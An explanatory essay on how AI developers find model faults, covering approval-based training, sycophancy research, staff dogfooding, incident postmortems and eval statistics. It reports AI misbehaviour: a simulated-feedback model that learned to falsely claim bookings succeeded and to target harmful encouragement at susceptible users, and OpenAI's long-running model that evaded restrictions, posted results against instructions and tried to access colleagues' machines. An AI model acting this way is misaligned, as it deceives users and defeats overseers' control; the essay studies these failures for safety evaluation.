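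A company sees only the proxy, which in this example keeps improving between d = 2.7 and d = 6 while true quality falls by more than half. To know when to stop, the company needs a separate measure of quality, which an A/B test that counts thumbs-ups doesn't provide. Nobody has published values of a and b for thumbs-ups, and a reward model is only a rough substitute for human judgement, so the formula can't show how much approval training is too much for a product like ChatGPT.

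### Training on hearts

Meta has published an unusually detailed test of such training on real users. People who use its Meta AI chatbot can mark a reply with a heart, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained versions of Llama 3 on a mixture of this reward and two others, for helpfulness and safety. In a live A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts:

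| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 100,000 messages | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 110 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 128 | −16% | 2.8% |

The hearts went up, mostly in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, and the model's tone became more cheerful, but its helpfulness and safety scores went down. Because people often give a heart as they leave, the most heavily trained version also began producing out-of-place goodbyes, for instance in reply to gibberish. Replies from both trained versions contained about half as many follow-up questions as the original model's.

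OpenAI chose HH partly because people came back to it, but it was too eager to keep them talking. The model that Meta trained on heart reactions had the opposite fault and tried to end conversations early. In each case the fault followed from the signal the company had picked and had little to do with what the person needed.

Han and colleagues still make a good case that such signals are useful. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, their reward model's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. Meta could therefore predict users' reactions before a release. People who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to be using the chatbot in the second week. A share of hearts 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. But people may stay with a product that does them no good. The reward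 model was also poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones, and it sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores.

### Models that single out susceptible users

It would be unethical to train a chatbot on real people to see how much harm it learned to do, so Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, talk with other models playing people who wanted therapy-like support, help with a booking, advice on a risky choice or a political discussion. After each round of conversations, they trained Llama towards the replies the simulated users had liked.

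Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking task, the tool failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In the therapy task, it learned to encourage violence or drug use by people who wanted encouragement.

In another version of the therapy task, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users and give them harmful encouragement, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. This fault is very hard to detect from average approval. Suppose that harmful encouragement raises approval among the susceptible 2% from 20% to 90%. Overall approval then rises by 1.4 percentage points, which would look like a small improvement in an A/B test. A reviewer who read 50 random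 conversations would see one susceptible user on average.

When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three-quarters of the training examples. Having a second model veto harmful examples worked better, but in the booking task the trained model then stopped lying and started talking people out of booking, which is harder to detect.

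Williams and colleagues' experiment shows that even when most users don't reward a chatbot for harmful behaviour, a company can't rely on their feedback to train it away. The experiment doesn't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for harming them, because the researchers built that susceptibility into their simulated users.

### What people approve of

Ratings from real users suggest that the problem exists outside simulations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined conversations with Claude for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will distort a person's beliefs or that the person will hand over moral judgements or important personal decisions to the model. Severe risks were rare, and the most common, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a sample of more than 500,000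 rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

Ratings were also above average when the person had visibly come to believe something false. They were well below average when people had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, often with signs of regret. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later told Claude "it wasn't me". So ratings can reflect a harm once the person has recognised it. These figures come only from people who chose to leave a rating, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply.

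Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which companies train to predict which reply people will prefer. This one was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. For each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, they generated 32 replies and used the preference model to select among them. The selected replies were about as disempowering as replies picked at random. A broader training target seems to avoid the bias of raw thumbs-ups towards disempowering replies, but it does little to make such replies less likely.

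Controlled experiments can show whether flattery causes harm. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 leading models with people. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

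The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model that either took their side or disagreed. Those whose model took their side became 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. People judged the conflict the same way whether the model's tone was warm or machine-like, and whether or not they were told that the advice came from an AI.

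Some of these people may have been in the right, in which case they were not wrong to feel surer. The other two experiments avoid this problem by using invented versions of disputes in which the crowd had already judged the person to be at fault, and the effects there were larger. A more serious limitation is that Cheng and colleagues compared flattery only with disapproval, so part of the gap may come from being criticised.

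In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants either discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or used none. Those with the flattering AI consistently found their conversations more helpful than the neutral group did, and felt more understood as the weeks went on. But they were less satisfied with their dealings with other people, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose the flattering one, mainly because they felt best understood by it and found it easy to talk to.

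The loss of satisfaction is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The flattering AI had no significant effect on how much time people spent with others, how well they felt others understood them, or how open they were to being wrong. Still, a company that looked only at ratings and preferences would have picked the flattering AI. It would have had to survey people about the rest of their lives to find any harm.

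### The case for listening to users

Companies that ignore their users make mistakes too. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Offline tests missed the problem with HH, but users complained as soon as it was released. Companies have traditionally paid annotators to rate replies by written guidelines instead, but annotators' priorities may differ from users'.

A company that discounts users' approval also risks being paternalistic. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes some ChatGPT users who complained that they could no longer trust its praise, and others who valued its support and used it as an accessible form of therapy. A company needs more evidence than its staff's dislike of a gushing tone to overrule such users for their own good.

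Users' reactions are more informative when users can tell whether the model's answer was good. A programmer finds out fairly soon whether code runs, but someone who asks whether to leave a partner may not know for years whether the advice was good. Cursor can therefore learn more from its users' reactions than the maker of a companion chatbot can, although Cursor's model also learned to avoid risky edits.

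Users' written replies contain more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports clear improvements over strong baselines, including on reasoning tasks, from training on people's own follow-up messages and conversation histories. The data was a fixed collection, so this doesn't test what happens when the model's habits influence the next round of feedback. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes learning directly from the message that follows each reply. Such messages are easy to over-interpret. If someone asks for a shorter email, the model shouldn't start shortening its legal advice. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) therefore aims to identify when each requested change should apply, and treats some messages as giving no reliable reason to change anything.

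In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested careful reading of feedback over much longer periods, with small models and simulated users. Each night the model trained on the day's attempts that a separate judge had accepted. One judge counted polite thanks as success, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night. An improved judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. In shopping tasks, where users could see what the model had bought, four of its five runs stayed close to a run trained on the true results for two weeks, then slowly declined. In customer-service tasks, the customers couldn't see whether the model had done the work. Although the judge interpreted their reactions correctly, 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had said thank you.

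Feedback can't reveal what the user didn't know, however carefully it is read. Asking later may help, because by then the traveller has found out whether the booking exists. But waiting would slow down a company that retrains its model every few hours, and Han and colleagues found that long-term signals such as continued use are hard to predict from individual replies. Some people also never discover the error. Sharma and colleagues saw people act on false beliefs that Claude had endorsed, and most of these people kept those beliefs.

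### A trial that would settle the question

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have already run a trial of roughly the right kind, in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month. According to the summary in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), the assigned versions made no significant difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. This correlation doesn't show whether heavy use made people lonely or lonely people used it more. The trial also didn't test the effect of training on approval, because it compared ways of using ChatGPT, such as voice and text, and not ways of training it.

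A decisive trial would train three versions of a model from one checkpoint, differing only in the user feedback they learned from. One would get no feedback, one would get immediate thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, and one would get users' opinions of the same replies a month later. The company would randomly assign consenting adults to a version and leave the versions unchanged for six months, recording ratings and return visits as usual. Independent researchers would measure outcomes that no version had been trained on, such as whether the advice was correct, whether people regretted acting on it, and how their relationships and dependence on the chatbot had changed. They would also have to follow up with people who stopped using it, since those who stay are likely to be satisfied.

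The trial would need about 400 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found. Detecting the same effect within a susceptible 2% of users would take about 20,000 people per version. Alternatively, the trial could recruit susceptible people deliberately, with a rule for stopping early if they came to harm.

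If the version trained on thumbs-ups got the best ratings and did at least as well on the independent measures, the GPT-4o episode would look like a case of giving thumbs-ups the wrong weight, which OpenAI could correct. If it got the best ratings but did worse on the independent measures, collecting more thumbs-ups would only measure the wrong thing more precisely. If the version trained on later judgements did best, companies could learn from their users' opinions but would have to wait a month for them.

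## What employees and early testers find, and what they miss

An employee who finds a fault can describe it, show the whole conversation to the engineer responsible and try a fix the same afternoon, whereas a thumbs-down rating doesn't show what went wrong. Anthropic and Cursor depend heavily on feedback from employees, and internal use exposed the failures of OpenAI's long-running model. But in the eight months to April 2026, Anthropic's tests and staff both missed five faults in Claude, some of which lasted for weeks. Employees are mostly skilled programmers, and many of them weren't running the same software as customers.

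### How Anthropic and Cursor use their own staff

Anthropic's employees call themselves ants, so they call dogfooding, or using their own products, "antfooding". Every interviewed Cat Wu, the product manager of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, for *The Secrets of Claude Code From the Engineers Who Built It*, published on 29 October 2025. She estimated that 70 or 80% of technical employees used Claude Code every day and that a new post appeared in the feedback channel every five minutes. If her estimate of the posting rate is right, the team gets about 100 posts in an eight-hour day.

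The Claude Code team gives staff each new feature first and soon learns whether they like it, whether it has bugs or whether to remove it. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, recalled in Latent Space's *Claude Code* that the tool itself also went first to a core team and then to all of Anthropic's engineers and researchers. The chart of daily internal users rose almost vertically for days, which persuaded the team to release it.

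The researchers who train Claude use Claude Code, so they run into the model's weaknesses in their own work. Cherny told Every that the work has to be hard, because all models seem about equal on easy tasks. His interviewer was Dan Shipper, whose company often tests models before release. Shipper had found it easy to tell straight away whether a new Claude model was better when he used it in Claude Code, but very hard when he used it in the chat app. Early impressions are therefore probably more reliable for coding than for conversation.

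In AI Engineer's *Building Cursor Composer*, Cursor's Lee Robinson explained that users of Cheetah, an early prototype of the company's first Composer model, liked its speed but didn't find it clever enough for daily work. Cursor then aimed for a checkpoint that its own developers would use every day to build the product. Training the model to run several tools at once and to search code by meaning helped it reach that goal.

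This is a demanding test because Cursor's developers can switch to any of the major rival models, but they can also use different models for different tasks. Robinson planned his work with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex and had Composer carry out the plans.

TechTalks' *Why Cursor’s custom coding LLM challenges AI giants* (2025) notes that CursorBench, which is based on the work of Cursor's engineers, also scores whether new code follows a project's existing practices. But if those engineers never do a certain kind of work, neither their daily use of the model nor the benchmark will show how the model handles it. OpenAI's replays of coding work have the same weakness when they use only employees' sessions.

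### The goblins

Staff can notice odd habits that no test measures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After users complained in November 2025 that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI began checking its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the model's launch, but the company didn't find that especially alarming.

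With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a bigger increase in mentions of goblins, and OpenAI looked for the cause. It found that while training its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality that users could choose, it had unintentionally rewarded metaphors about creatures. Nerdy replies were 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per reply as the rest. The habit had also spread to replies without that personality.

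When employees began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they immediately noticed the model's habit of mentioning goblins. By then the habit was strong and some of them knew about it. It had been much harder to spot in GPT-5.1, where a single mention seemed harmless. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company could only add an instruction to suppress the habit in Codex.

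### What early customers report

Early customers can test a model on work that its maker's staff don't do. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes how four companies tried Claude Opus 4.6 in the days before its release. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, gave the model to experienced lawyers and ran its own legal benchmark, on which the model scored 90.2%. The team at bolt.new, a service for building apps, avoided sharing early impressions so that they wouldn't influence one another. For one of its developers, Opus 4.6 found the cause of a chart bug on the first attempt, after the previous model had failed to fix it in at least five. An engineer at Shopify said he had no substantial feedback to give, which had rarely happened in earlier trials.

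Anthropic published this account four days after the launch to promote the model, and the customers' comments are almost all praise. According to the account, some feedback was less favourable and testers influence the version Anthropic releases, but it describes no faults they found or changes Anthropic made in response.

A similar promotional article describes how Cursor, a sceptical customer, tested Claude Fable 5. In one CursorBench task, the user blames the wrong part of the code, which tests whether the model will challenge them. Anthropic reports that when Fable 5 scored unusually well, Cursor's engineers suspected cheating and read its reasoning on the hardest tasks before accepting the result.

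Customers still found a problem with Opus 4.6 soon after its release. In Claude Code, the model sometimes thought for so long at its default setting that the program seemed to have frozen, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The four early customers may have missed this, because they were mainly testing the model for their own products and projects.

### OpenAI pauses a long-running model

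OpenAI's July 2026 account of its long-running model describes the best-documented case of internal use exposing serious misbehaviour. The model, which had recently disproved a famous conjecture in geometry, was designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, it often kept looking for ways around restrictions, whereas earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user.

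During one internal benchmark run, the model posted its results on a public website. It followed the benchmark's rules, which called for public posting, over its instructions to share the results only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in a series of record-setting entries. In another case, the model tried to get solutions that others had submitted privately.

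OpenAI had designed its tests for models that work for shorter periods, and many of its safeguards checked one action at a time. A long-running model can take a series of steps that each look acceptable but lead to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained this one to remember them better. It gave users a better view of what the model had done, and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

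OpenAI then replayed a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. The company judged everything they missed to be of low severity, a fairly broad category that included one failed attempt by the model to enter other employees' machines without good reason. OpenAI restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards for several weeks. It hasn't published how many people used the model or how often it misbehaved.

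OpenAI says it identified the problems because access was limited and monitored. It doesn't say whether any employee complained first. Employees may have contributed mainly by giving the model long, difficult tasks that the tests lacked. Someone who receives a correct answer after ten hours has little reason to read everything the model did, so a company that relied on complaints alone might have missed the same failures.

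### Faults that got past Anthropic's staff

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of drops in Claude's quality, the April 2026 update and Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). Together they cover six problems:

| Problem | Dates | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | 30 days |
| Stray characters and errors in output | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | 8 days |
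| Faulty word selection | 25 August to 12 September 2025 | Up to 18 days, depending on the model |
| Less thinking by default | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | 34 days |
| Claude Code lost earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | 15 days |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April 2026 | 4 days |

The first three of these were in the systems that run Claude, and the others were in Claude Code and related products. None came from a change to the model's weights, so a checkpoint can pass every test and still give customers worse answers because the company has changed the systems or products around it.

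The server fault at first sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong server. On 29 August 2025, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made it much worse, and two days later it peaked at 16% of requests. After one request went to the wrong server, the user's next messages were likely to go there too, so some people had a run of bad replies while others saw nothing wrong. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

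Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The word-selection fault was also erratic, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the company admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped it isolate two of the faults.

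Staff misjudged the first change in 2026 even though they had the relevant evidence. To stop Claude Code from appearing to freeze, Anthropic reduced the default amount of thinking from high to medium. In its tests, medium had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon complained that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, and Anthropic reversed the change after 34 days.

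A bug caused the lost reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning so that the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software cleared it at every later turn too, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past several human and automated code reviews, the software tests and employees' own use of the product. An experiment running only inside the company made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to the display hid it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

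The last change was an instruction to Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in its final reply. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline. Later, a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop in scores on one test. With a drop of that size, an employee who normally succeeded at 80 tasks out of 100 would succeed at two or three fewer, too small a difference to notice in ordinary work.

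Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code rather than the version used to test new features. It didn't say how many already did. Newer products could have the same problem. In July 2026 Wu told the blogger Simon Willison that an internal version of Claude Tag, which works in a team's chat channels, was landing 65% of the product engineering team's code changes. Staff who rely on a tool that much will notice many faults in the version they use, but they can miss faults that occur only in the public one.

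Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had meanwhile cancelled their subscriptions. An outside analyst, Stella Laurenzo, examined 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that she found Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of her claims. Still, this kind of analysis can reveal a change that nobody would see in their own few sessions, and a company could run it on its employees' sessions every day.

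### Putting staff on the public version

OpenAI tried the remedy that Anthropic later promised. In autumn 2025, customers complained that Codex had become worse, although OpenAI's own use and main product statistics showed no immediate sign of a decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the company moved all employees to the same setup as customers, improved the feedback command and sorted through more than 100 reports a day.

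The investigation found several small problems but no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Codex lost accuracy when it repeatedly summarised a long conversation to save space, and a bug that sometimes made it switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. OpenAI also thought that customers' setups had become more complicated, so some complaints may have reflected changes in how people used Codex.

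At least one fault remained after the investigation. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, johnzfitch says he traced a problem with how Codex ran other programs to a version released on 1 October 2025. He reported the cause on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day, 100 days after that release. Moving staff to the public version removes one reason they miss faults, but they will still miss a fault if their work doesn't trigger it.

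### How staff differ from users

Employees know how to avoid a product's weaknesses. In Every's *How to Use Claude Code Like the People Who Built It* (2025), Cherny says that newcomers often expect Claude Code to complete any task in one attempt. For complex work, he agrees on a plan with it before it writes code, which he says can double or triple the chance of success. Someone who works this way may rarely see the failures that frustrate beginners. Staff who know about the thinking setting can also change it, whereas most customers left it at Anthropic's default.

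Employee testers also work mostly on code. Wu's figure of 70 or 80% covers only technical employees. Cherny considers himself a fairly ordinary engineer and treats his own willingness to use a feature as a sign that others will, which is reasonable for a tool aimed at engineers. But he was surprised to find a data scientist at Anthropic using Claude Code, and people outside the company have used it to build health, finance and legal assistants. The Next Web questions how representative OpenAI's workforce is, because nearly all of it uses Codex while fewer than 1% of individuals elsewhere do.

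Cherny told Latent Space that employees use Claude Code for free, which is another way their experience differs from customers'. Anthropic believes the lost-reasoning bug also made customers reach their usage limits faster, a clue that an employee with no limit would have missed.

Staff may also hesitate to hold up a launch that colleagues have spent months preparing, though this is a guess from how workplaces operate, and none of these companies has published evidence of it. Dropping a feature is easier. Balic's *Dogfooding with Rapid Iteration for Agent Improvement* quotes Cursor's Aman Sanger as saying that his team can be honest about whether it finds a new feature useful, and drop it before users see it. More depends on the launch date when the product is a whole model, and speaking up may not be enough to stop the release. OpenAI's expert testers voiced doubts about GPT-4o, and the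 company released it anyway.

Conversations about personal troubles are probably the largest gap in staff testing, although no company has published figures on this either. People are unlikely to tell a chatbot about a failing marriage or a growing delusion on a work account, especially if colleagues might read the conversation. At the rate Wu described, Anthropic's channel would receive about 500 posts in a working week, and possibly none would be about the kind of conversation that ended in a crisis for some ChatGPT users.

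### Which source finds a fault first?

The published cases suggest a rough division:

| Source | Tends to find first | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Strange habits, and failures in long or difficult coding tasks | Faults that depend on customers' software, usage limits or private lives |
| Early customers | Mistakes in specialist work and problems with their own products | Faults that take more than a few days to appear |
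| Offline tests | Loss of a skill the tests cover, and known dangerous abilities | Faults nobody has listed, or that come from the systems around the model |
| A/B tests | Changes in what people use, keep or say they like | Rare faults, and harm that people enjoy |

The row on early customers is the least certain, because companies publish customers' praise and keep most complaints private. The table also leaves out ordinary users after release, who did the most to expose Anthropic's faults. Their reports are noisy, as the Codex investigation showed, but they cover far more situations than any group of testers can. A company can get some of this benefit by releasing a change to a small share of users first. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes this practice for ordinary software. Anthropic has promised more gradual releases for changes that might make Claude less intelligent.

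These cases probably make staff look worse at finding faults than they are, because nobody publishes a report when an employee finds a bug and a colleague quickly fixes it. A fair comparison would need a company's full list of faults, including those it fixed before release. For each fault, the company would record when it began, when each source first showed signs of it, how many people it affected and which version they were using. The company would also have to count each source's false alarms, because otherwise the source with the most reports would look best.

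Such a list could even give an estimate of the faults that nobody found. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If staff find n₁ faults, early customers find n₂, and m faults are on both lists, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose staff find 40 faults and customers find 30, with 12 in common. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. The two groups have found 58 different faults, so about 42 remain. The formula assumes that customers are no more likely to find a fault that staff found than one that staff missed. Staff and early customers are often programmers and tend to notice the same things, so the true number remaining would probably be higher.

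A company could also plant known faults. Anthropic has already tested its automated code reviewer on the code change that caused the lost-reasoning bug. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic could test people in a similar way by putting old bugs into some employees' copies of Claude Code, with their general consent, and timing how long they took to report them. If it randomly assigned half of those employees to the public version and half to the internal one, it would learn how much of the problem came from the software and how much from the way they used it.

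## How much a short trial can detect

A trial covers a limited number of conversations over a limited time, so even staff who reported every fault they met would miss those that didn't occur during it. With more users, a company can detect rarer faults and smaller changes, often within days. But a short trial can't reveal an effect that takes months to develop, however many users it has. And if a company keeps choosing models by the same test, its scores gradually become less trustworthy.

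### Rare faults

Suppose that 3,000 employees each have 20 sessions a day with a new model for a week, or 420,000 in total. If a fault occurs once in a million sessions, the expected number of cases is 0.42, and the chance that no employee encounters the fault is about e^(−0.42), or 66%. If customers then have a billion sessions a week, the fault will occur about 1,000 times in the first week.

A week without a case still limits how high the fault rate is likely to be. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n sessions is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. So after n sessions without a case, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the 420,000 sessions here, the limit is about one case in 140,000 sessions. At that rate, a billion sessions a week would still produce about 7,000 cases a week.

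The same rule gives the time a company needs for a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once. For illustration, compare the 3,000 employees with a release to 1% of customers:

| Fault rate | 3,000 employees | 1% of customers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 sessions | Half a day | 30 minutes |
| 1 in 1 million | 50 days | 2 days |
| 1 in 100 million | 14 years | 7 months |

These times assume that people recognise the fault whenever it occurs. If they noticed only one case in ten, the times would be ten times longer. Customers can find a fault only after it has happened to one of them, so relying on their reports is a poor way to look for dangerous faults. Replaying old conversations avoids exposing customers to faults, but OpenAI's Deployment Simulation can't measure anything rarer than one case in 200,000 messages.

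In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict faults too rare to appear in a test. For each prompt, they estimate the probability that the model will misbehave, even if it behaved well when they tried that prompt. They found that the probability for the riskiest prompt grows in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. For example, if the riskiest of 100 prompts causes misbehaviour once in 10⁶ attempts and the riskiest of 1,000 once in 10⁴, the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in prompts, it will be about 1.8 for 100,000 prompts, and the riskiest of those will cause misbehaviour about once in 60 attempts.

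When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such forecasts are coarse, but more useful than a test that finds nothing. They rely on the ten riskiest prompts in the sample, so an unlucky sample can make them inaccurate. They also depend on real users sending the kinds of prompts used in the test, and they cover only behaviour that someone has thought to look for.

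### Small changes

A test score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from what the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. If the model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 70% on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 66% to 74%. If a company tested two versions on separate sets of 500 questions, their scores would have to differ by nearly 6 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

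Companies usually give both versions of a model the same questions, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing the answers question by question. A hard set of questions lowers both scores, so this comparison removes much of the random variation that comes from the choice of questions. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that ignores every question on which the two versions agree.

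Suppose the old version gets 350 of 500 questions right and the new one gets 335. Based on the totals alone, a drop at least this large would happen about 15% of the time if the versions were equally good. But suppose their results differed on only 45 questions, and the old version was right on 30 of those. If the versions were equally good, this would be like getting at least 30 heads in 45 coin tosses, which happens less than 2% of the time. Comparing the results question by question therefore gives fairly strong evidence of a decline.

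Kübler and colleagues at Amazon tested whether making a model cheaper to run had made it worse. Across several benchmarks, they could detect drops in accuracy as small as 0.3%. Retraining a model probably changes more of its answers, which would make a drop of the same size harder to detect. An update can also raise average accuracy while the model starts to fail at questions its predecessor got right, according to *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026). No single warning sign, such as the new model's confidence in its answer, predicted those failures across all the tasks.

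A company can calculate in advance how many questions it needs. Power is the chance that a test will detect a change of a given size. Miller's formula is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference the company wants to detect. ω² measures how much the true gap between versions A and B varies from question to question, and σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each version's score on one question varies between attempts. K is the number of attempts per question. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84.

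In Miller's example, ω² is 1/9 and the scores don't vary between attempts, so detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions. If the scores do vary, with σ_A² and σ_B² both 1/6, it takes about 3,900 questions with one attempt at each, or about 1,260 with ten. Anthropic's staff and first tests missed a drop of about 3 points when the company told Claude to write less.

Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that variation between attempts is usually the larger source of error when comparing two models, so repeating attempts helps a great deal. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, two models normally have to differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant. Comparing them question by question and averaging over many attempts takes computing time, but it reduces this to between 2 and 4 points without needing any users.

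Related questions give less information than the same number of unrelated ones. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that its standard error was three times what the formula for independent questions gives, so the test is about as precise as one with a ninth as many unrelated questions. Similarly, many conversations with the same few employees give less information than the same number with different people.

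A/B tests often need far more data because they count uncommon events. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 1% of replies, and a new version raises this to 1.05%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the company needs this many replies from each version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.0105 × 0.9895) / 0.0005² ≈ 636,000

If the rate rose to 1.5% instead, about 7,700 would be enough. Cursor reported a 3.13% fall in dissatisfied follow-ups without giving a sample size. If 10% of conversations had such a follow-up before, the rate would have dropped to 9.687%, and an 80% chance of detecting that would require about 142,000 conversations per version. A popular product can collect that many conversations quickly, but a few hundred early testers can't.

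A short trial that finds no significant change may have been too small to detect one. *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes a way of testing AI agents that accounts for this. A new version fails if it does significantly worse by a margin large enough to matter. It passes only if the test found no significant decline and was large enough to have detected one that mattered. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the company has to collect more data or accept that it doesn't know whether the new version is worse.

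Checking the results too often makes false alarms more likely. If an analyst checks an A/B test five times at even intervals and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) recommends sequential tests, which account for repeated checks and let a company stop early if the evidence is clear. The company still has to decide how large a decline it would accept, and some of these methods assume that the results are independent.

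### Picking the luckiest candidate

Picking the best-scoring of many candidates, as OpenAI did for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, selects for luck as well as quality. If 20 versions are equally good and only chance separates their scores, the highest score will on average be 1.9 standard errors too high. On a 500-question test with scores around 70%, that is nearly 4 points. Versions of one model tend to fail the same questions, so the errors in their scores are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the excess falls to 2.7 points.

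*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem on LM Arena, then known as Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by visitors' votes. It found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there shortly before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate ranking for vision models. Companies didn't have to publish the scores of variants they chose not to release.

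To test how much chance affects scores, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. A 20-point lead corresponds to winning about 53% of votes, so models of similar or even identical quality can rank differently.

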